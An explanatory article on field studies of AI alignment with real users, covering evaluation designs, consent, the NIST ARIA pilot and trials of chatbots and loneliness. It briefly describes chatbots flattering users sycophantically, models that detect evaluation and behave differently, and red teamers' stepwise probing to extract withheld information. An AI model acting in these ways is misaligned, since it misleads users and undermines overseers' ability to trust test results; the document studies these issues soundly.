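# Field studies of AI alignment with real users: methods, harms and ethical limits

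## What a field study of alignment is

A field study of alignment examines how well an AI system serves people in the setting where they use it or live with its effects, such as a clinic, a phone, a social media feed or a public road. Most evidence about AI behaviour comes instead from tests in which a developer gives a model a fixed list of questions and a program or a paid rater marks the answers. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they do not involve the people the system affects, so they do not show whether it helps or harms them in daily life.

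Alignment is how far a system's behaviour serves what its users and the people it affects want or would endorse, rather than only the measure its builders optimised. This is one of many definitions. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and called their definitions "diverse and often shallow". Some researchers mean that a machine's objective function (the quantity it maximises) should match a person's. Others state a broad goal without saying how to reach it, and a few never define the term. McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. If they are right, researchers can't assess alignment by examining a finished model alone and need to observe the process.

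"Want or would endorse" covers two things that often differ. A person may want to watch one more video at midnight and regret it the next morning. Researchers can see what people want from their clicks, but they usually have to ask later to learn what people endorse. They can reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two they record.

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in how the system behaves, including people who never use it. When a doctor uses an AI assistant, the patient is also a stakeholder and has more to lose than the doctor. A bystander is someone exposed to a system under test who neither uses it nor agreed to the test, such as a cyclist in the lane next to a driverless car.

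### Misalignment, incompetence and misuse

When an AI system harms someone, the cause may be misalignment, but it may also be incompetence or misuse. A misaligned system pursues the wrong goal. For example, a chatbot trained on its users' approval might praise a man's plan to put his savings into a hopeless restaurant, because praise earned approval in training. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or the users' interests. An incompetent system has the right goal but fails to achieve it, as when a medical chatbot makes a mistake converting units and gives a nurse the wrong dose. In misuse, the system may work perfectly, and the harm comes from what the user is trying to do. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user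 who plans a biological attack with a model's help.

The main reason to distinguish mistakes, misuse and misalignment is that they need different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, sorts harms by what would prevent them. Ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, should deal with most mistakes. Misuse calls for security and limits on deployment, and misalignment calls for better oversight of what the model does. A fourth group, structural risks, often needs a separate remedy for each risk. Reducing one kind of harm can also increase another, since a system that faithfully does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse of future general-purpose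 AI.

Researchers who record only a chatbot's wrong answers cannot tell whether it was incompetent or its training rewarded the wrong behavior. One way to check is to change the framing while keeping the facts the same. If the chatbot lists the restaurant's problems when the plan belongs to a stranger, but omits them when the user says the plan is his own, then it had the knowledge and the fault lies in what training rewarded. If it misses the problems both times, incompetence is more likely. Testing a more capable model can also help, because greater capability tends to reduce incompetence but may make flattery more effective.

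### How the harm arrives

Physical harm is injury, illness or death. A misaligned system can cause it directly when it controls a machine, as when a delivery robot tuned only for speed cuts across people on the pavement. More often, at least with chatbots, the harm happens when a person acts on the system's advice. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, use the example of a patient on lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, who asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. Lisinopril makes the body retain potassium, so a supplement can push the level dangerously high. A chatbot whose training favoured quick, reassuring answers might say yes, and the patient would then take the supplement.

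Psychological harm is lasting damage to a person's state of mind or ability to cope, such as severe distress, emotional dependence or losing track of what is true. The conversation itself causes this harm, usually slowly. Training that rewards long, pleasant exchanges also rewards warmth and agreement, whether or not they are good for the user. Ibrahim and colleagues describe several ways the harm builds up. Slight biases, repeated, can shift how someone makes decisions. Empathetic replies that are harmless once can, over months, lead to attachment or dependence. Some behaviour, such as a model claiming to have human-like desires, may appear only several turns into a conversation. The researchers imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but the student's judgement and emotional life would still drift. The two kinds of harm are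 also connected, since a user who relies on a sympathetic chatbot may put off seeing a doctor.

### Why tests of the model alone fall short

Ibrahim and colleagues find three faults in the usual tests. The tests are static, with one prompt and one reply. They assume a universal user, although people differ in dialect, expertise and state of mind, and models adapt their replies to who the user seems to be. They also have weak construct validity, meaning they may not capture what the researcher set out to measure. For example, a classifier can find manipulative language in a reply, but it can't show whether the reply changed anybody's decision, because the test has no reader.

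Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, give an example of poor construct validity. A measure of harmful stereotyping counted associations between pairs of words, including harmless ones such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". They propose evaluation at three layers: what the system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects institutions and society at large. For misinformation, the first layer covers whether a model produces false statements. The second covers whether people believe them, which depends on who is reading and how the product labels its output. The third covers damage to public trust, which depends on things like the strength of a country's fact-checkers. Most of the existing evaluations they surveyed, as of October 2023, were at the first layer.

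Vishwarupe and colleagues put the point as a formula. Deployed behaviour is

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S the scaffold (the instructions, memory, tools and interface that developers wrap around it) and C the context, including who the users are and who supervises. Picture two clinics with the same model. One passes each question straight through. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current drugs and allergies before it recommends anything. The model is identical and the advice is not, so no test of M alone could tell the clinics apart. This shows that model tests are insufficient, which is some way short of useless. If a model gets a drug interaction wrong under every scaffold anyone has tried, a clinic would like to know.

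To see how much scaffolds matter, the same researchers gave three models the same 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under each of four scaffolds, producing 180 transcripts. The scaffolds differed only in their standing instructions. One was plain, one instructed the model to clarify the request first, one to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one to state its confidence and assumptions and offer ways to check the answer. Two raters, who did not know which scaffold had produced which transcript, scored how well each reply would help a user verify it, from 0 to 2. The averages below cover the 12 prompts that left out information the model needed.

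| Model | Plain instructions | Verification scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The verification scaffold took Claude to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama's drop could be chance, since its differences across the four scaffolds were not statistically significant. The raters were scoring roughly what the scaffold told the model to write, so Claude's perfect mark is close to a measure of following instructions. The result for GPT-4o, an older model, seems inconsistent with the paper's own illustration, in which GPT-4o earns full marks under the same scaffold. The sample was also small, with twelve transcripts per cell. The most important limitation is that no user was present, and nobody knows whether a real patient would have checked anything. Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves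 treat the result as evidence about interaction and at most an upper bound on what a deployed system would do. The result still suggests that a scaffold that works on one model may fail on another, so each combination needs to be tested.

Some models can also now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for that year's report by an international panel of experts. To the extent that this happens, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in deployment.

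### Four designs, from most control to least

Researchers have less control in the field than in the laboratory. Weidinger and colleagues describe a "realism trade-off" in which contrived laboratory experiments give better insight into causes, but their results may not carry over to real use. Such experiments lack ecological validity, which is how closely a study's conditions resemble those in which people really use the system.

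In a **staged test**, researchers recruit people, set them tasks and control nearly everything about the interaction. They can look for dangerous behaviour safely by using a proxy, a harmless or easily measured stand-in for the outcome of interest. A staged test can show that a failure is possible and what triggers it. The typical error is to assume that people with nothing at stake behave as they would in everyday use. Samples also tend to be small, and Weidinger and colleagues note that participants are often white, educated and from rich democracies. Some researchers replace participants with simulated users, which are language models playing the part of people. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this promising when exposing real people would be wrong, as with teenagers who form attachments to chatbots, but they also cite work in which simulations misrepresented marginalised groups.

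A **randomised trial** assigns people to conditions by chance, for example by giving a chatbot to a random half of the volunteers. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the condition if it is larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. When people in different conditions would influence each other, researchers use cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician, to the same condition.

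A good trial also has a primary outcome, the one result by which the researchers agree in advance to judge it. Suppose a chatbot has no effect at all, and the researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Without a primary outcome, they could report only the false alarm. Even a well-run trial can be misread if people assume that its average result over a few weeks applies to every user and will last. If most users benefit slightly and a few are seriously harmed, the average may still look fine.

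An **A/B test** is a company's randomised comparison of two versions of a product on its live users. It combines the random assignment of a trial with a real setting, so in one respect it avoids the trade-off. With enough users, it can also detect very small effects. But the company gives up control over who takes part and what else is going on in their lives, and it normally sees only what the product records. The typical error is therefore one of construct validity. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that companies already evaluate deployed systems this way and need no help from academics. They reply that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a system meets the company's goals, but not whether users could check what it told them or had to clean up its mistakes. That seems right, though it is a criticism of what companies choose to measure. A company could also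 randomise two versions and ask people a month later whether they were glad of the advice.

In an **observational study**, researchers look for patterns in conversation logs, health records or diaries without assigning participants to different conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues rate real chat logs above every other source for ecological validity, and the volume of logs lets researchers find rare events that a trial would miss. The typical error is to mistake correlation for cause. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or a bereavement may have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. Access is also a problem, because companies hold the fullest logs and the public collections come from people who chose to share theirs. Researchers can partly address these problems by pairing logs with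 repeated surveys of the same users, or by using an event that split users almost at random, such as the release of a feature in one region before others.

### Consent, review and stopping

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that researchers who study harm in people need to understand the harmful dynamic without inflicting it on their participants. Medicine and psychology have three standard protections. Informed consent means that participants agree to take part after hearing what the study involves and risks, and that they keep the right to withdraw. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. A stopping rule is a condition under which the researchers halt the study to protect people. For example, a trial of a companion chatbot might stop once a set number of participants report thoughts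 of suicide. The rule is fixed in advance because researchers halfway through a promising study have a strong incentive to wait for more data.

These protections weaken as studies move towards real life. Volunteers in a staged test sign a consent form, but bystanders don't. Weidinger and colleagues point out that user tests often escape the ethics scrutiny that psychology experiments get, and that some have damaged users' well-being as a result. Asking for consent can also distort the results, because people who know what a researcher is looking for may behave differently, and this tempts researchers to skip it.

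### What it means when nobody gets hurt

A study will often end with no serious harm on record. How reassuring is that? Suppose a harm strikes each user with probability p during the study, independently of the others. One person escapes it with probability 1 − p, and all n people escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that still fits a clean record, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

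Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a study with no events among n people cannot exclude rates up to about 3/n at 95% confidence. The approximation is good when n is above about 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 (−ln 0.01).

A four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT published in 2025 had 981 participants. If none of them had suffered a particular harm, the upper limit on the rate of that harm would be 3/981, or about 0.3%. That is a decent result for a trial, but in a product with a million users, up to about 3,000 people could still be harmed.

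In this rule, n is the number of people exposed to the suspected cause. If only half of the 981 had used the suspect version, the limit would double to 0.6%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups. The limit is much higher for small subgroups. If the sample includes 50 especially vulnerable people and none of them experiences the event, a rate of 6% remains possible. The rule also assumes that the participants resemble the eventual users, which is probably untrue of volunteers who pass a mental health screening.

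*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, also recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many people they followed and for how long. If a trial's questionnaires never mention self-harm, the researchers will record none, however much occurs. If they follow people for four weeks and find no events, that doesn't show whether any would occur later.

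Researchers can also use the rule to work out how large a study must be to exclude a given rate of harm. To exclude a rate of one in 10,000, they need to observe about 30,000 people and find no cases. Most trials are too small for this, but conversation logs and health records commonly cover that many people. For the same reason, driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The rule doesn't help with common problems such as loneliness or low mood. Many people have these in any given month without using a chatbot, so the count will never be zero, and researchers need a comparison group to tell whether the system added to it.

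## Recruited testers and harmless stand-ins for risk: the NIST ARIA pilot

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops measurement methods and standards, has run a staged test of several chatbots at once. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, ARIA 0.1, which was the pilot for a NIST programme of the same name as the paper. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the application discusses a television series without giving away episodes the user hasn't seen. In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits the user's diet, and in Pathfinder, it plans a trip.

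NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used a short script of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they normally might. Each field tester began with a "free play" conversation on any topic, then worked through a scenario, sending as many messages as they liked, and filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

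NIST recruited the testers itself, so nobody came across the applications by chance. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) committed the programme to following standard protocols for research on people and to getting approval from NIST's Research Protections Office before enrolling anyone.

### A plot twist in place of a secret

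All three scenarios use harmless failures as proxies for real risks. In the red teamers' instructions, reprinted in NIST (2025), a leaked plot twist is a "stand-in" for leaked private, proprietary or dangerous information. A recipe that ignores the user's diet represents the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and an invented landmark represents any confidently worded falsehood in a model's output.

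*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, a draft by Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), gives the reasoning for using TV spoilers as a proxy for private information. NIST won't run tests with personal data, so the proxy removes the sensitive content but keeps the ways people try to get it. Someone who wants to know how a series ends might ask directly, then ask around the subject, then claim to have already seen the last episode, and someone who wants a stranger's home address could try the same steps. The proxy also protects participants, because red teamers who succeed see only spoilers.

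NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A harmless proxy can preserve the likelihood but not the severity. An application that leaks a spoiler in one conversation out of ten is a nuisance, but one that gives instructions on growing a pathogen at the same rate would be a disaster.

The likelihood of failure may not carry over either. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but few train them to withhold TV plots, so an application could leak spoilers freely and still refuse to help with a pathogen. It could also resist a mildly curious volunteer but fail against a thief who has a month to try. Spoilers seem a good enough stand-in for learning how people probe a chatbot, but a poor one for estimating how often dangerous information would leak. Evaluators could check this by giving the same applications a task closer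 to the real risk, such as guarding the medical records of invented patients, and seeing whether the ones that leak plots also leak records.

The link between meal planning and harmful bias is weaker still. In the 2024 draft, the scenario was meant to represent worse performance for some groups or in languages other than English, although NIST ran the pilot only in English. An application that includes flour in a meal plan for someone with coeliac disease has probably made a mistake about ingredients. To test whether it works less well for some groups, NIST would need enough testers from each group to compare them.

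### From 1,582 annotations to one score

Seven annotators read 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations. They judged, for example, whether the application worked as claimed, whether its information was out of date, and whether it had violated a guardrail, a rule about what it must share or withhold. Four of the annotators made 964 of the annotations, all about risk. Only 65 annotations concerned the quality of the content, and 62 concerned how the conversation went.

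The testers gave their own assessments in questionnaires. Field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, such as from unhelpful to helpful, and said whether the application had shown them a spoiler, a forbidden ingredient or a false travel fact. They also estimated how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had made and how many had worked.

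NIST reports 49 guardrail violations among 267 calibrated judgements (18%). Calibration usually means that annotators first agree on how to read a question. Among the non-calibrated judgements with a clear answer, 185 of 630 were violations (29%), so the rate may depend a good deal on how annotators apply the rule. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users would encounter a violation, because the dialogues include attacks by red teamers. An application violates a guardrail if it reveals information it should withhold or withholds information it should share, so the count also combines two opposite failures.

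NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires in a scoring tree called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Every answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for combining these numbers. At each of the three levels of testing, the answers to each question produce a question score, and the question scores produce one score for annotators and one for testers. The mean of those two is the score for that level, and the highest of the three level scores is the overall score. In the pilot, the tree covers only "validity and reliability", roughly whether the application does its intended job, which is closer to competence than to alignment.

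The published numbers for Application C, a meal planner, let a reader check this. Scripted model testing has no human testers, so its score is simply the mean of five annotator scores:

(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30

For field testing, the mean of the seven annotator scores is 3.56. The five questionnaire scores are 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59, and their median, the middle value, is 2.03. Then:

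(3.56 + 2.03) / 2 ≈ 2.80

Red teaming comes to 3.39, so the overall score is the maximum of 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80, which is 6.30.

The calculation matches the published score only if this step uses the median of the testers' scores and the mean of the annotators' scores. Greenberg and colleagues list the median as a rule for field testing without limiting it to one group, but using it for both groups would give Application C about 2.5 in field testing.

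The choice between median and mean matters more for Application B, which discusses TV series. Its five questionnaire scores are 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.00, so the median is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. Using the mean would lower its field testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46. Red teaming would then become its worst level, and its overall score would drop from 4.29 to 3.55.

### Why the levels disagree

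| Level | A (travel) | B (TV spoilers) | C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

This table should be read down the columns, not across. NIST warns that comparisons between applications are not meaningful, because each application is a different system doing a different task and the scores don't yet account for uncertainty. Application C may look worse than Application A only because its script was harder. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also rules out using the programme for certification or oversight.

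Results for the same application differ greatly between levels. Application C looks bad when a script questions it and fairly good when people use it, while Application B looks better with the script than with people.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for Application C's gap. Users may have missed faults that annotators spotted, the application may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble what people ask a meal planner. The published scores make the first unlikely to explain much. Annotators also read the field-test dialogues and answered five of the same questions used for the scripted test. On those five, their average score for Application C falls from 6.30 with the script to 2.84 with real users. Annotators judged both, so most of the gap must come from the conversations themselves or from chance.

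The script itself could plausibly have made the application look confused. Its prompts request July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs in one version after another: for a vegetarian, for under $50, for someone with a nut allergy, then "the more raw, the better". A request for a version for a coeliac patient is followed immediately by a question about whether the recipe shouldn't include cheese. Two of the prompts open with "Actually, this is what I meant", which makes no sense without the previous message. If the software sent each prompt as a new conversation, even a good meal planner would have looked confused.

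Application B's gap has a different source. On the same five questions, the annotators' average rises only from 2.29 to 2.88. Most of the remaining gap comes from the testers, whose score was 5.00. If NIST converted the seven-point scale evenly, 5.00 is the midpoint, so the typical tester was neutral on whether the application was helpful or satisfying. On the question about spoilers, the score was 0.00, meaning the typical tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed any.

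One reading is that the guardrail worked but the application wasn't very useful, perhaps because it withheld too much. That would matter for alignment, since these users wanted to learn about a series as well as avoid spoilers. A script of three questions about *Friends* could easily miss this problem. More generally, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance.

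These results come from very few people. Greenberg and colleagues collected questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and annotators labelled 196 sessions for these scores. Each field testing score therefore reflects at most 19 people, and fewer if NIST divided them among the applications. Even if none of the 19 had met a particular failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 15%. Greenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that Application C's high marks in model testing come from small samples. Taking the worst level as the overall score is cautious, but it lets one noisy level decide the result.

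On the question about low-value information, the three applications score 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three score 4.69 in red teaming. Three different systems doing different tasks would probably not score so similarly if the question measured something about each of them. The scores may reflect how the annotators used the scale, or some step in the processing.

### Are recruited testers stakeholders?

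Most field testers had very little at stake. Their instructions for each scenario open with "Suppose you want". A tester who isn't taking the trip loses nothing if the itinerary is impossible, so they have no reason to check the train times. In their draft, Schwartz and colleagues call the setting "quasi-real world conditions", which seems about right.

Meal Planner comes closest to real use, because testers could enter their own dietary needs. Someone with a nut allergy knows what she can't eat better than an annotator does, and she will probably read the ingredients more carefully than a tester who made up a diet for the test. But the questionnaire covers only whether she would cook the meal, not whether she did or what happened.

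The design document by Schwartz and colleagues lists "potentially impacted individuals" among ARIA's stakeholders, which would include a guest who eats the meal or a person whose address leaks, but the pilot gave such people no role as testers. It also required that each application could be reset to the same starting state and left long-term use for later evaluations, so it couldn't detect dependence or any other harm that builds up over weeks.

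Recruited testers are therefore real users of the application, but mostly stand-ins for the people it will affect. NIST could get closer by recruiting people with coeliac disease who have to plan this week's meals anyway, and calling them a week later, but a wrong recipe could then make somebody ill. As testers have more at stake, the proxy becomes less harmless and the study needs more safeguards, such as a dietitian who checks each recipe before anyone cooks it.

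### The planning manual and FRAME

To fix problems with the pilot, NIST plans to give some questions more weight than others, report uncertainty, and decide during the design of the evaluation which questions count toward which score. In ARIA 0.1 it made that decision after testing, which risks letting the results influence the scoring, as in a trial with no primary outcome set in advance.

On 18 September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application. Unlike the 2025 report, which described what NIST did with seven applications, the manual gives other evaluators a guide to work from. The order of steps therefore matters more, because an organisation that copies the pilot's scoring without its warnings could easily end up ranking products on the answers of a dozen people.

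*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), by two researchers who worked on ARIA's design, proposes a much larger version of ARIA's testing with people. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, would have thousands of people work remotely through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. Participants would describe their experience more than rate the system, reporting where it confused them, when they worked around its answers and when they gave up. Software would log whether they overrode its recommendations or went back to their old way of working.

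FRAME would also run scripted chatbot sessions on the same scenarios and label both sets of conversations with the same criteria. This could settle the kind of question that Application C raised, because different tasks could no longer explain a gap between the scripted and human results. Large trials would also help to bound the rate of rare failures. If 3,000 people used a system and none met a particular failure, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at 0.1%. These are plans. The white paper reports no results and leaves the formulas for its measures to later work. Sponsors would pay for the trials, and Schwartz and Waters promise a firewall to keep sponsors out of decisions about methods and publication.

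Larger panels don't solve the problem of stakes, since FRAME also relies on proxies. Schwartz and Waters defend this by pointing out that, for example, researchers can't ethically induce severe emotional dependence on an AI system to study it. They accept that a proxy can mislead when nobody has checked it against what it represents. Part of their answer is to recruit specialised panels, such as qualified nurses, and recreate the constraints of their workplace. A nurse would notice a dangerous dose that a general panel would miss, but she would still be working without a patient and probably without the competing demands of a ward.

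## A four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT and loneliness

NIST's short sessions could not capture loneliness or emotional dependence. To study these, researchers need people to keep using a chatbot for weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial of this kind with ChatGPT. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

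The researchers gave each participant a new ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit. Those who finished the study received $100. The researchers randomly assigned each account to one of three modes: text, voice with instructions to be more engaging than usual, or voice with instructions to be more distant and professional. Within each mode, some participants got a daily prompt on a personal subject, such as a treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as how to budget, and some chose their own subjects. This made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each at the end. The modes overlapped a little because the researchers could not stop the voice groups from typing on the platform.

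An ethics board approved the trial. The researchers preregistered it by filing their questions and outcomes with a registry before they began. They asked whether the mode or type of conversation would change any of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What participants reported | Scale | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How isolated they felt | 1 to 4 | Start of trial |
| Time with real people | How many relatives and friends they were in touch with or could turn to | 0 to 5 | Start of trial |
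| Emotional dependence | How far they felt they needed the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use | Signs of compulsive or excessive use | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

The scale for time with real people counts the people a participant is in contact with, not the hours spent with them, so someone who saw the same two friends half as often could keep the same score. The late baseline for dependence and problematic use is also a weakness, because anyone who became dependent in the first few days would already have a high score.

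The trial had four outcomes and no single primary one. Comparing each voice mode with text, and each assigned topic with free choice, on all four outcomes makes 16 tests. If the tests were independent and the conditions had no effect, at least one false positive would be more likely than not.

### What the assigned conditions did

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants were, on average, less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but also socialised less. ChatGPT may have caused neither change. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the same people would have changed without one. People who join a study at a low point often feel better a month later whatever the study does. Phang and colleagues list a group without a chatbot among the things they would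 add if they ran the trial again.

The comparisons between conditions are more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them. In the March 2025 results, participants in both voice modes reported less loneliness, less dependence and less problematic use than those who typed, after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had used ChatGPT. Among people who used it for longer, those with the neutral voice reported less social contact and more problematic use than those who typed. Participants given personal prompts were lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but less dependent and less prone to problematic use. These differences faded as use increased.

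Adjusting for time spent with ChatGPT loses some of the benefit of randomisation. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them lonelier, comparing people who talked for equal lengths of time would hide that harm. The people compared may also differ from the start, since somebody who spends an hour a day with a professional voice may have been lonelier to begin with than somebody who spends it with an engaging one. This may matter here, because among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with free choice of subject.

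In an October 2025 revision of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. That seems the safer reading of the results. It doesn't prove that the engaging voice is harmless, because most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes over the month. The engaging voice used more emotional language than the neutral one, but it is less clear that participants did the same.

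Dropout is another reason for caution, since only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial. If people dropped out of some conditions more than others, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Anyone who found the conversations upsetting also had a reason to leave, so finding no harm among the 981 would not show that the other 1,558 were unharmed.

### Why heavy use may not be the cause

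Heavy use was associated with worse outcomes much more consistently than any assigned condition was, but the researchers did not randomise how much participants used ChatGPT. Participants who used it for longer tended to end the month with less social contact, and the heaviest users also showed more dependence and problematic use. The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change (r² = 0.047).

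ChatGPT may have replaced some of participants' contact with other people, but those who already had less social contact also tended to use it more (a correlation of −0.09). Although the researchers adjusted for each person's starting level of social contact, they couldn't adjust for everything that happened during the month, such as a break-up that left someone with fewer friends and led him to talk to ChatGPT more.

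Participants with little social contact at the start tended to gain some, but Phang and colleagues point out that regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if ChatGPT did not help isolated people. An unusually low first score is partly due to chance, such as a bad week, so the next score is likely to be closer to the person's average.

A trial could test whether use causes loneliness by randomising how long people use ChatGPT, for example by capping some accounts at five minutes a day and asking the other participants to chat for 45. A gentler trial could send daily reminders to a random half of the participants. If the people who got reminders talked more and became lonelier than the rest, use would be the likely cause, provided the reminders affected loneliness only by increasing use.

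### Logs and a survey from the same company

Besides running the trial with recruits, Phang and colleagues studied how ordinary customers used ChatGPT. They compared heavy users of its voice mode with a random sample of other voice users. Heavy users were those who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. To protect privacy, language models labelled the conversations for signs such as loneliness, requests for support or the chatbot's use of pet names, and no human read them.

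Published totals for this material differ because they use different units. Phang and colleagues report over 3 million conversations and about 36 million automated classifications, or roughly 12 per conversation. Five broad classifiers ran on every conversation, and up to 20 narrower ones ran if a related broad one detected something. MIT Media Lab's *openai mit research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* gives "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which probably refers to the classifications, since the numbers are so close. It can't refer to conversations or people. The trial has separate totals of 31,857 conversations and more than 300,000 messages.

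Most heavy users almost never triggered a given classifier, but a small number triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. A trial of 981 people would contain few such users, so researchers need logs to estimate how common severe distress is among ChatGPT users.

The survey drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The survey appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, and users could ignore it. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, so many of the people the survey was meant for may never have seen it.

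In a preliminary set of 398,707 logged conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared between three and ten times as often in voice as in text. When people were randomly assigned to voice or text in the trial, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice draws people into emotional conversations. They suspect that people who want emotional conversation choose voice, which would explain both results. An analyst with only the logs could mistake that choice for an effect of voice.

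### Varying how hard a model seeks a relationship

In the ChatGPT trial, two wordings of the instructions separated the engaging voice from the neutral one. A larger trial, by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, controlled the model's behaviour more finely. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, worked with Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings outsiders can alter. As it processes text, the model represents it as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a steering vector, a list that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour such as simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and added a multiple of it:

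h′ = h + λv

where h is the model's internal representation, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. They used five doses from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it very warm. A participant can talk a chatbot out of a written instruction by asking it to behave differently, but in tests the steered model hardly moved.

The 2,028 adults who signed up were chosen to match the British census on age, gender and race. They talked to their version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end, and dropout did not differ between conditions, so the comparisons are considerably easier to trust than those in the ChatGPT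 trial.

Compared with people who used relationship-avoiding versions, people who used relationship-seeking versions reported 6.0 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended and felt 10.3 points more understood, on scales from 0 to 100. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm over four weeks is unlikely. Participants who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

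In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was four points. Developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, and these ratings would favour warmth that people like less after a month. Engagement and attachment were strongest at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5). The median model released in 2025 is at about 0.28 on the same scale, so commercial products are closer to the peak than to the cold end.

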